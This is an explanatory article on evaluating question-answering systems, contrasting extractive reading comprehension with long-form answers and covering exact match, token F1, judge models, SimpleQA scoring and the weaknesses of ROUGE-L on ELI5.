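# Evaluating Long-Form Question Answering Compared with Extractive Reading Comprehension

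## What the two kinds of question ask for

Question answering is the part of natural language processing that deals with programs that answer questions asked in ordinary language. Researchers compare these programs on datasets, which are fixed collections of questions. Most questions come with at least one reference answer, which the makers of the dataset accept as correct. The difficulty of grading depends mostly on the kind of answer the questions call for. A few lines of code can check whether a program answered "gravity", but two good paragraphs on how rain forms may share hardly any wording, so somebody has to read them.

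In extractive reading comprehension, the program receives a passage and a question and must return a span, an unbroken stretch of words copied from the passage. In short-answer question answering, the answer is still a name, a date or a phrase, but the program may have to produce it without a document. Long-form question answering requires an explanation of several sentences, usually in reply to a "why" or "how" question.

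### Answers copied from a passage

In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) described how they built the best-known extractive test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. They drew 536 articles at random from 10,000 prominent ones in English Wikipedia, split them into paragraphs and discarded any paragraph shorter than 500 characters. Crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, then spent about four minutes on each paragraph and wrote up to five questions about it in their own words. The interface disabled copying and pasting to keep them from lifting the paragraph's phrasing. For each question, the worker highlighted the smallest segment of the paragraph that answered it. This produced 107,785 questions. For the development and test questions, two more workers marked their own answers. Workers who disagreed mostly differed over whether to include an optional phrase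 ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough") and seldom over what the answer was.

One of the paper's examples is a paragraph about precipitation that includes the phrase "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity".

Rajpurkar and colleagues required answers to be copied from the text because spans are easier to evaluate than free-form answers. Three years later, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) reported in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* on a competition that tested whether reading programs could cope with unfamiliar kinds of question and text. They converted 18 existing datasets to the span format, and the first reason they listed was again that extractive answers are easier to evaluate "with stable metrics".

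Requiring the answer to be a span of the passage limits the number of possible answers. A passage of M words contains M(M + 1)/2 spans, because a span that starts at the first word can end in M places, one that starts at the second can end in M − 1 places, and so on down to a single place for the last word. A 120-word passage, about the SQuAD average, therefore has 120 × 121 / 2 = 7,260 possible answers. Only 590 of them are five words long or shorter, and SQuAD answers average about three words. A grader could, in principle, mark every possible answer right or wrong before any program had seen the question.

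The extractive format limits which questions a dataset can include. To fit it, Fisch and colleagues kept only those questions in DROP, a dataset about quantitative reasoning, whose answers appeared word for word in the text, which excluded any question whose answer had to be calculated. They did much the same with multiple-choice questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that their setup might exclude the highly interpretative questions found in standardised tests. In SQuAD 2.0, the later version of their dataset, only 1.4% of the questions are "why" questions.

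The questions in *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) are less closely linked to passages, because quiz enthusiasts wrote them for human players with no passage in view. The researchers collected 95,956 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then looked for evidence. They searched Bing for each question, excluded the trivia sites, and downloaded the top ten remaining pages. They also added the Wikipedia articles on any people, places or things the question mentioned, then kept the documents that contained the answer as a string of text.

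That last step assumes that a document containing the answer also answers the question, which is sometimes false. For example, one question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. A page that calls *The Guns of Navarone* a 1961 war film contains the right string but has no information about the campaign. When the researchers checked by hand, the documents contained the information needed to answer 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions. This has little effect on grading, because the answer is nearly always the name of a definite thing. In a sample of 200 answers, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles. Because the questions do not depend on a passage, researchers can also test a program on them without giving it any documents.

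### Answers that someone has to write

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) collects questions that can't be answered well by extracting a span of text. They come from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where users ask for explanations simple enough for a small child and other users write them. A typical question is how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. The researchers took threads up to July 2018 and kept questions that had at least two more upvotes than downvotes and at least one answer that met the same threshold. This left 272,000 questions, each with its highest-scoring answer as the reference.

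ELI5 answers average 130 words, compared with 3.2 and 2.0 in the span datasets SQuAD 2.0 and TriviaQA. "Why" questions make up 44.8% of ELI5 and "how" questions 27.1%. Supporting text comes from the web, as in TriviaQA, but no single sentence contains the answer. The researchers gathered 100 web pages per question and condensed them into a document of about 860 words. They read a sample of 500 of these documents and found that 65% contained the complete answer and 92% contained something relevant.

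The most important figure for an evaluator is that in 63% of the threads, at least one other answer also passed the vote filter. The reference answer is therefore just the most popular of several acceptable ones. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>520</sup> different strings of 130 words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible answers among them are still far too many to list in advance, unlike the 7,260 spans of a SQuAD passage.

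### Where the line runs

Answer length does not distinguish the two kinds of question. The "long answers" in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches used in the MRQA competition, are regions of a Wikipedia page, which a program can copy out without explaining anything. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collected long answers both to closed factual questions written from Wikipedia pages and to open-ended questions from users of Yahoo! Answers. The answers may look alike, but a closed question still has a definite fact at its centre that a grader can look for.

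Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, needed a sharper test because they were assembling 1.3 million human choices between pairs of long answers from material that mixed real questions with requests for poems, code and restaurant tips. Under their definition, a long-form question must express a single, well-defined need for information that takes a detailed answer of several sentences to meet. The answer must explain, reason or describe a process, and it must rest on facts or argument. The definition excludes bundles of loosely related questions, as well as requests for advice, opinions or recommendations. It also excludes anything that a single fact, a yes or no, a formula, a piece of code or a creative work would answer.

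The definition's wording leaves some room for dispute. One example given with it is "Is it true that chameleons change color primarily to blend in with their surroundings?" Grammatically, "yes" or "no" would answer this, but the researchers count it as long-form because the asker presumably wants an explanation of the biology. An earlier set of examples also included a request to identify a half-remembered ex-prisoner who came to America to train soldiers. A name would seem to be enough to answer that question, and the revised set omits it.

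How well do people agree when they apply such a definition? Raw percentages flatter them, because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts this. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a case in which two obstetricians each label 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, which is 85%. One of them calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. If each had handed out labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of the traces. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

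(0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement, so values from different versions are not strictly comparable.

Jahan and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected score that is more stable when one label is much more common than the other. Five annotators labelled 100 questions from a public chatbot site as long-form or not, and their agreement was 0.65. The researchers then revised the definition based on the annotators' comments and repeated the test on longer, more borderline questions, mostly of the sort people post in online communities. Agreement fell to 0.55, but because both the definition and the questions had changed, we can't tell from the drop whether the revision helped. If chance agreement was one half, a typical pair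 of annotators gave the same label to about 82% of questions in the first round and 78% in the second. That is good enough to sort a large collection, though a noticeable minority of questions will always be arguable. An automatic filter based on the definition classified about 96% of the ELI5 questions it labelled with confidence as long-form.

### Gravity, and why it rains

The running example is a pair of questions about the weather. The extractive question, from SQuAD, is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and its answer is "gravity". The long-form question is "Why does it rain?" Both ask for a cause, but "gravity" fully answers only the first. It is a true but nearly useless answer to the second, because it doesn't explain how the drops form.

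A complete answer to the long question should contain four key points:

1. Moist air rises and cools.
2. Its water vapour condenses on tiny particles.
3. The droplets grow by merging or through ice crystals.
4. They fall once the rising air cannot hold them.

The first point applies to all the kinds of rainfall explained in *Rain*, a page by the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. The other three follow the United States Geological Survey's *Precipitation and the Water Cycle*, which adds that the particles are dust, salt or smoke and that a single raindrop takes millions of cloud droplets to form. Another meteorologist might write a slightly different list. Here are three answers to grade against this one.

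- Answer A: "Moist air rises and cools. Its water vapour then condenses on tiny particles in the air."
- Answer B: "Moist air rises and cools. Its water vapour then condenses on tiny particles in the air. The droplets grow by merging with one another or through ice crystals. They fall once the rising air can no longer hold them. Falling raindrops are shaped like tears."
- Answer C: "Drizzle consists of drops less than half a millimetre across. Snow consists of ice crystals. Sleet consists of frozen raindrops or of snowflakes that melted and froze again. Hail consists of balls or lumps of ice."

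Answer A stops halfway. Answer B is complete, but its last sentence is false. According to USGS's *Raindrops are Different Shapes*, small raindrops are spherical and larger ones look more like a hamburger bun. Every sentence in answer C agrees with the definitions that NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, gives for these forms of precipitation ("sleet" has its American sense here), but the answer doesn't explain anything.

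Two fractions help to say this exactly. Precision is the share of what an answer contains that is right. Recall is the share of what ought to be there that the answer contains. For a short answer, one can count words. If a program returns "falls under gravity" where the reference answer is "gravity", one word of its three is right, so precision is 1/3, and it has found the only word required, so recall is 1. For a long answer, the things to count are claims, single statements that one can check as true or false, and key points. The share of claims that are true is the answer's factual precision. The share of key points covered is its completeness, which is a form of recall. Treating each sentence above as one claim gives these figures:

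| Answer | True claims | Factual precision | Key points covered | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 1.0 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 0 of 4 | 0.0 |

Answer C would be impossible in the word-counting version, where both fractions count the same shared words, so if one is zero the other is too. In the long version, the grader checks whether the answer's claims are true and which of the listed key points it covers, so an answer can get a perfect score on one check and zero on the other.

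For the short question, the evaluator only has to decide whether a response is the right answer. "Gravity" is right and "wind" is wrong, and the awkward cases, such as "the force of gravity", are about wording. For the long question, the evaluator has to decide at least four things: whether the answer is true, complete, relevant and easy to follow. Specialists consider these things when they judge long answers. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of answers and explain each choice. The experts mentioned factual accuracy most often, and ease of understanding most often decided their choice. Completeness also mattered. One explanation faulted an answer for discussing a bionic ear when the question was about learning speech with a hearing implant, which is much the same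 problem as in answer C.

Counting does not measure ease of understanding at all. If the five sentences of answer B were put in a random order, so that the drops fell before the vapour had condensed, its factual precision would still be 0.8 and its completeness 1.0. The counts also do not determine which of the three answers is best. Answer C is presumably last, but whether a complete explanation with one silly mistake is better than half an explanation with none depends on how heavily a mistake should be penalized. The experts whom Xu and colleagues hired often disagreed on that kind of weighting.

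## Scoring a short answer

To grade a short answer, an evaluator has to decide whether it means the same as a reference answer. For years, researchers automated this decision with a short script that compares text strings.

### Exact match and token F1

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored SQuAD with a script that became the usual choice for short-answer tests as well. It works in four steps:

1. Put the response and the reference answers into a standard form by ignoring capitals, removing punctuation and deleting "a", "an" and "the".
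2. Compare the response with every reference answer to the question.
3. Keep the best of those scores.
4. Average the results over all the questions.

The script compares strings in two ways. Exact match gives 1 if the strings are identical and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives part marks. It ignores word order, counts the words that the two strings share, and turns the count into a precision and a recall, as with "falls under gravity" above. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

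F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When the two differ, the harmonic mean lies closer to the lower one, so a program can't get a high F1 by padding its answer with every word that might be right.

The SQuAD annotators' disagreement over the monsoon trough illustrates the scoring. Suppose a program returns "movement of the monsoon trough" and the reference answer is "monsoon trough". Step 1 deletes "the", leaving four words in the response. Exact match is 0. Two of the four words are right, so precision is 0.5, and both reference words are present, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. If another annotator had marked the longer phrase, step 3 would raise both scores to 1. Without that second reference, if the test had only one other question and the program answered it perfectly, its averages would be 50% on exact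 match and 83% on F1.

Giving partial credit for shared words is crude. A program that answers "not gravity" when the reference is "gravity" gets 0.67, more than the 0.5 it would get for "falls under gravity".

To measure human performance under these rules, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the second answer to each question as if a program had produced it, using the other answers as references. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 on the test questions. Most of the 23 points lost on exact match come from optional phrases like the one above rather than from misreading. An exact match always earns full F1, so the extra 9.8 points on F1 must come from the 23% of answers that failed exact match. Those answers had an average F1 of about 0.43, as one would expect from a mixture of near misses and real disagreements.

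### Aliases, and questions with no answer

A matching script depends heavily on its list of reference answers. Nearly all TriviaQA answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, so Joshi and colleagues could easily lengthen the list by accepting any alias that Wikipedia records for the same thing. Numbers and free phrases have no such aliases, so for these the script accepts only the quiz site's answer.

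Joshi and colleagues read 100 of one program's responses that the script had marked wrong. Three were valid answers missing from the list of aliases, and in three more cases the reference answer was wrong. Another 12 were partly correct, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars", which has a token F1 of 0.67.

Some questions have no answer in the passage, so a matching script needs a special rule for them. A program scores 1 on both measures if it declines to answer such a question and 0 if it returns any answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) describes how crowdworkers wrote 53,775 of these questions for SQuAD 2.0. One question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales. The passage mentions the treaty without naming it, but also names the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is a plausible wrong answer.

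Under this rule, a program that declined every question would score 48.9% on the test set, because 4,332 of its 8,862 questions have no answer. The programs that the researchers tested estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and declined when it exceeded a threshold tuned on the development questions. The best of them reached an F1 of 66.3%, while people reached 89.5%. The same program design had reached 85.8% on the original SQuAD. The human score came from a majority vote over several people's answers, and the researchers thought the 2016 human scores on the original SQuAD, which came from one person's answers, were probably too low.

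When the researchers checked 100 of the new, supposedly unanswerable questions by hand, they found that 7 had an answer in the passage. A program that gives that answer scores 0 on the question.

### Where string matching breaks down

Scores for short answers became unreliable when programs began to answer in full sentences. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They drew 301 questions at random from NQ-Open, a short-answer version of Natural Questions, and collected responses from 12 systems. Ten searched Wikipedia for passages before answering. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI that answered from memory. The zero-shot version saw only the question, and the few-shot version also saw 64 sample questions with their answers.

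The 12 systems produced 1,490 different question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers judged each pair right or wrong with the help of a search engine, without knowing which system wrote the answer or whether it was the reference answer. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%, kappa 0.73), and a third person settled those. The researchers then added the accepted answers to the reference list and scored every system again.

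All 12 scores were higher when people graded the answers than under exact match, by 24 points on average. The systems that searched Wikipedia gained between 13 and 22 points. Zero-shot InstructGPT rose from 12.6% to 71.4%, and the few-shot version rose from 33.9% to 75.8%, the highest score. The few-shot version's lead over the zero-shot one shrank from 21 points to 4, so most of the apparent difference in knowledge was a difference in style, presumably because the sample answers had taught the few-shot version to be brief.

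The undercount was larger for some systems than for others, so it distorted their ranking. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between exact match and the human verdicts was 0.23. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, so exact match put roughly 41 pairs in the same order as people did and 25 in the opposite order. Token F1 was only a little better, with a tau of 0.37.

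The researchers sorted the 493 pairs that people had accepted and exact match had rejected:

| Reason for the mismatch | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different wording | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Question with many right answers, not all on the list | 20.6% | The United States Postal Service, as an example of a government monopoly |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960", for when the American flag gained its 50th star |
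| Ambiguous question or wrong reference answer | 14% | "Mestizos" for the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the reference answer was "K'iche" |

Some numbers also differed only slightly, such as "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees". Another common case in the top row was a full sentence containing the right answer, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the reference was "1995". A better way of comparing answers would fix most of these failures, but it would do little for the bottom row, where the fault lies in the question or the reference answer.

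### Replacing the string comparison

One fix is to write each reference answer as a regular expression, a pattern that can match several wordings. Kamalloo and colleagues tried this on 444 questions from a 2002 evaluation that came with such patterns. Pattern matching ranked the seven systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. But it scored the systems 9.9 points too low on average, and someone has to write a pattern for every question.

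Another approach is to train a model to recognise equivalent answers. BEM was trained on pairs of answers to SQuAD questions that people had labelled as equivalent or not. Given a question, a reference answer and a response, it decides whether the two answers match. A judge model does this without special training. In the study, the researchers gave InstructGPT the question, the reference answer and the candidate, and asked whether the candidate was correct. For example, the question might be what Beijing was previously called, with "Peking" as the reference and "Jicheng" as the candidate. String comparison can't connect the two names, but a language model may have learned the connection from its training text.

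Of the 493 good answers that exact match had rejected, BEM still rejected 217, InstructGPT 149, and GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, 137. The system rankings also moved closer to the human ranking, with a tau of 0.70 for BEM and 0.75 for InstructGPT. A tau of 0.75 means that InstructGPT and the human graders ordered about 58 of the 66 pairs of systems the same way.

This kind of repair is possible because the evaluator still wants to know whether the answer is correct. Whether Jicheng is an old name for Beijing is a yes-or-no question, and people with a search engine can usually find the answer and agree on it. The string comparison was an easily computed substitute for that judgment. With a better substitute, the average over questions is again roughly the share that the system got right.

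Judge models agree with human graders more often on a yes-or-no verdict than on a finer scale. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), a judge model graded students' short answers to science questions. It matched the human label for 76% of answers (kappa 0.51) when choosing between correct and incorrect, and for 57% (kappa 0.34) when choosing among five grades. Even the agreement on correct versus incorrect is modest, perhaps because students write loose phrases and sentences where other tests ask for names and dates.

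Kamalloo and colleagues also found that automatic judges can accept wrong answers containing unattributable detail, meaning statements that no source supports. People had marked 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's 301 answers wrong, and 47 of those contained such detail. For example, when asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, the model wrote a fluent, detailed reply about Jack Nicholson, who won in 1976. InstructGPT, acting as judge, accepted 30 of the 47, while BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. Those 30 wrong answers added about 10 percentage points to the zero-shot version's score, and the InstructGPT judge ranked it first, at 77.1%. An equivalence test compares one fact with one reference answer, so it cannot check the other facts in a long reply, which have no reference.

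*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem on a larger scale. Its dataset, EVOUNA, contains human verdicts on five systems' answers to about 3,000 questions from Natural Questions and 1,900 from TriviaQA. GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, served as the automatic judge. On Natural Questions, it ranked Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose replies were long and full of extra information, last of the five. The paper prints two sets of human scores that disagree, but Bing Chat comes first in one and second in the other.

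The same study scored the chatbots' long replies with a looser kind of string matching, which only checked whether a reference answer appeared somewhere in the text. In the paper's main comparison, this method ranked the five systems in the same order as people did on TriviaQA and swapped only one pair on Natural Questions. Its TriviaQA scores were all too low by a similar amount, between 7.4 and 8.1 points. The method can still accept a reply that mentions the reference answer in order to deny it, and it doesn't match "8 September 2010" with "September 8, 2010".

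### How evaluators grade short answers now

Judge models have since taken over much of this work, even on older datasets. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses GPT-5-mini to grade NQ-Open, where exact match was once the standard. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) applies exact match first and sends only the answers that fail it to a judge model. A large judge is not always necessary. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a small judge model's accuracy differed from a much larger one's by 1.4% on average, and the small one was usually stricter. *SciEGQA* (2025), a test on scientific documents, has five different models grade every answer.

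Leading models now do so well on TriviaQA and Natural Questions that the scores no longer separate them. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a harder test that OpenAI built. It has 4,326 questions, and the question writers could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong. They also had to make each question easy to grade, under rules that seem to address the mismatches in the table above. They had to ask "what year" instead of "when", and "which city" instead of "where". Each question had to have only one answer, which could not change over time. A second person then answered each question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two answers matched.

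A judge model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One sample question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The response "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect because the guess about van Dijk contradicts the reference answer, even though it is hedged. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the judge on two. Other checks have found lower accuracy. In a small test for *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a judge model was right about 92% of the time on short answers.

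The reference answers also contain errors. Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of the finished questions to a third person, and the judge model marked 56 of that person's answers wrong. Of those 56, 15 were correct, 13 were the third person's own mistakes, and 28 were due to faults in the questions or reference answers. From this they estimated an error rate of around 3%. One faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and reputable websites disagree on the date.

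*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the test down to 1,000 questions. Most of the questions removed were repetitive (119 had asked about the founding of Colombian municipalities) or came from websites that restrict AI companies' use of their pages. Late in the process, the researchers dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That is four times OpenAI's estimate. The earlier steps probably raised the figure, since the researchers had preferred questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong.

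In that paper's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of the questions correctly from memory and GPT-5 answered 50.9%. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, also from memory. Haas and colleagues report that models that could use tools scored nearly perfectly.

These scores are hard to compare when models can decline to answer. SimpleQA's main metric is the F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct, i incorrect and n not attempted, it equals 2c / (2c + 2i + n). Wei and colleagues point out the loophole that a model always gains by guessing when it is at least 50% sure, but the break-even point is lower. Leaving a question blank adds 1 to the denominator, while a guess with probability q of being right adds 2 to the denominator and an average of 2q to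 the numerator. Guessing therefore helps whenever q is more than half the F-score the model would otherwise have, so a model with an F-score of 38% gains by guessing whenever it is more than 19% sure.

The alternative is to subtract a penalty for each wrong answer. The last column here subtracts one point, applied to Wei and colleagues' figures for two models of 2024:

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
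|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 |

GPT-4o ranks first on F-score but falls well behind once wrong answers are penalized. Evaluators choose the size of the penalty based on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports the plain share of correct answers from the research group's own runs of the test. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has added an instruction to each question that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so the scores partly reflected willingness to guess. The average refusal rate among the retested models fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired the old scores. The new scores compare models' knowledge more fairly, but a model gets no credit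 for recognising that it doesn't know an answer, which SimpleQA's makers also wanted to measure. Epoch AI also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated, which usually means that test questions were in its training data.

Judges' instructions differ as well. OpenAI's prompt required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. Haas and colleagues wrote an accepted range into each numerical reference answer. If the reference is 8,282 United Nations volunteers, anything from 8,199 to 8,365 counts as correct. On the 1,073 questions they had at that stage, this change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4%. A response that lists several possible answers without settling on one was incorrect under OpenAI's prompt but is "not attempted" under theirs. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart of the test, found the judge too ready to label irrelevant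 or garbled replies "not attempted" and narrowed that category.

The most important difference is in how extra detail is graded. Haas and colleagues told the judge to grade only the part of a response that directly answers the question and to ignore the rest, as long as it doesn't contradict the reference answer. The SimpleQA prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a model's input into its parameters, tells the judge to mark a response incorrect if it adds a false claim. A reply that names the right person and then invents a date of birth could therefore be correct under the first prompt and incorrect under the second. Ignoring the invented date is reasonable if the asker wanted only a name.

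## What happens when a paragraph is scored by word overlap

To score whole paragraphs, researchers borrowed *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), a family of scores from automatic summarisation that compare a machine's summary with summaries people wrote. Fan and colleagues used these scores for ELI5, and one of them, ROUGE-L, became a standard choice for long-form answers. Like token F1, it combines precision and recall over shared words, but it counts only words that appear in the same order in both texts.

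### How ROUGE-L works

The L stands for "longest common subsequence", the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Other words may come in between. If the answer has m words, the reference has n words and the subsequence has L words, then precision is L/m and recall is L/n. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Some versions give recall more weight, and researchers often multiply the result by 100. When a question has several reference answers, the evaluator usually keeps the highest score, as the SQuAD script does.

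Suppose the reference is "warm air rises and cools". One program answers "warm air sinks and cools", which is false. The longest common subsequence is "warm air and cools", so L is 4. Both texts have five words, so the score is 8/10 = 0.80. Another program answers "moist air expands upward, losing heat", which is true and means much the same as the reference. The only shared word is "air", so L is 1. The answer has six words, so the score is 2/11 = 0.18.

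ROUGE-L takes word order into account, so it catches some errors that token F1 misses. "Warm air cools and rises" contains exactly the words of the reference, so its token F1 is 1, but its ROUGE-L is 0.6. However, ROUGE-L gives every word equal weight, so one wrong word lowers the score less in a longer text. The four true sentences of answer B, the complete explanation of rain, contain 39 words. If they are the reference, an answer that copies them but changes "rises" to "sinks" scores 38/39, or 0.97.

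### The study that exposed the problem

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) describes a system that led the public ELI5 leaderboard and investigates why it did so well. A retriever searched Wikipedia for the seven passages that best matched the question, and a generator wrote an answer from the question and those passages. The generator was a language model pretrained on old books and then trained on ELI5. On the leaderboard's test questions, the system scored 23.2 on ROUGE-L, compared with 14.1 for RAG, an earlier system that also combined a retriever with a generator.

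To find out what such numbers meant, the researchers scored some answers that no one would accept, along with answers from real people. These are the results on the 1,507 validation questions, the ones that developers use for checking a system before the final test:

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| A random answer from the training set | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another retrieval system | 18.5 |
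| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| The closest match between two human answers | 26.2 |

Copying the question scored higher than two published systems, probably because a question contains names and topic words that also appear in the answers. On the test questions, the copied question (16.9) scored slightly below BART + DPR (17.4), but the random training answer still beat RAG.

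The system also outscored the longest human answer. The researchers showed volunteers a question with both answers in random order and asked which one answered it better. The volunteers chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time, with 18% ties. On factual correctness, they preferred the human answer 76% of the time and the system's answer 2% of the time.

Two features of the comparison lowered the human score somewhat. The researchers compared the longest human answer with the other human answers to the same question, so it had one fewer reference to match than the system did. Reddit users can also read earlier answers before they post, and may deliberately say something different. These features explain part of the 3.2-point gap, but not why a copied question came within 1.2 points of a human answer.

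Comparing the answers was hard for the 20 human volunteers, who were mostly graduate students in computer science and didn't know the subjects of many questions. They could search Wikipedia but still found it difficult to judge whether a technical answer was correct. They took about two minutes per pair. The hardest answers to judge were right in one part and contradictory or repetitive in another, which was common in the system's output. Often both answers read fluently, and the volunteers had to read on to find the one that strayed from the question.

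### Answers that did not depend on the documents

In another experiment, Krishna and colleagues gave the system random Wikipedia paragraphs instead of the retrieved passages when it answered. Its ROUGE-L score fell only from 24.42 to 24.20.

Such a small change is weak evidence on its own, because ROUGE-L also barely distinguished RAG from a random answer. The researchers therefore looked for other signs that the system had used its documents. About 52.3% of the words in its normal answers also appeared in the retrieved passages, compared with 51.2% for answers it wrote from random paragraphs without seeing the retrieved ones. Volunteers preferred the normal answers 40% of the time and the random-paragraph answers 33% of the time (78 votes to 64), a margin that could easily arise by chance. With a setting that produced more varied wording, they preferred the random-paragraph answers, 37%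 to 31%. Poor retrieval doesn't explain these results either, because random paragraphs scored slightly higher than the retrieved ones even on the roughly 23% of questions where the retriever had found a correct document.

The leaderboard had a partial safeguard in one of its scores, which was zero whenever the system's top document was not one that annotators had linked to the answer. This checked whether the system found a good document, but not whether the answer used it. Krishna and colleagues pointed out that someone could submit a retriever and an unrelated generator and still do well.

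In extractive reading comprehension, an evaluator can see where an answer came from, because an answer such as "gravity" is a span of the passage. A program that reads the wrong passage usually can't return the right span. The facts in a generated paragraph may come from the documents or from the model's training, and an evaluator can seldom tell which from the wording.

Documents had more effect on later models. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, tested larger models with relevant and random documents on 271 ELI5 questions. They measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The perplexity of GPT-3.5's answers was 6.1 with no documents, 6.8 with random documents and 11.6 with relevant web pages, so the relevant pages clearly changed what it wrote. Chen and colleagues suggested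 that the 2021 system had learned to ignore documents because those in its training rarely contained anything relevant, and because it could rely on memorised answers. A changed answer is not necessarily grounded, since a model can use a document and still add claims that the document doesn't support.

### Test questions with twins in the training set

Fan and colleagues had tried to prevent memorisation by drawing the validation and test questions only from those with no close neighbour by TF-IDF similarity, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. Krishna and colleagues found that many near-duplicates remained. Their retriever found the seven most similar training questions for each of 300 validation questions. Three crowdworkers then marked each pair as the same question, a different question on a similar topic, or unrelated, and the researchers checked the labels.

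At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, and all of them had a training question on a similar topic. The true figure could be higher than 81%, because the workers who looked for paraphrases saw only seven candidates per question, but it is imprecise because their agreement was low (kappa 0.29). An automatic paraphrase detector flagged only 44% of the validation questions, which would still be far too many, and it often missed paraphrases with different wording.

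The TF-IDF filter probably failed for the same reason that ROUGE-L does: two people can ask the same thing in different words.

It is less clear how much the overlap raised scores. Krishna and colleagues' system scored 24.3 on questions with a paraphrase in the training data and 24.8 on those without, though the second group had only 53 questions. The system may have gained little from memorised answers, or ROUGE-L may be too crude to detect the gain. A program that returned the longest answer to any of the seven similar training questions scored 21.1, ahead of RAG and BART + DPR. Choosing the training answer closest to the reference would have scored 28.5, above every system on the leaderboard. A real system could not do this because it would need to see the reference, and some of the gain must be luck because there were so many answers to choose from.

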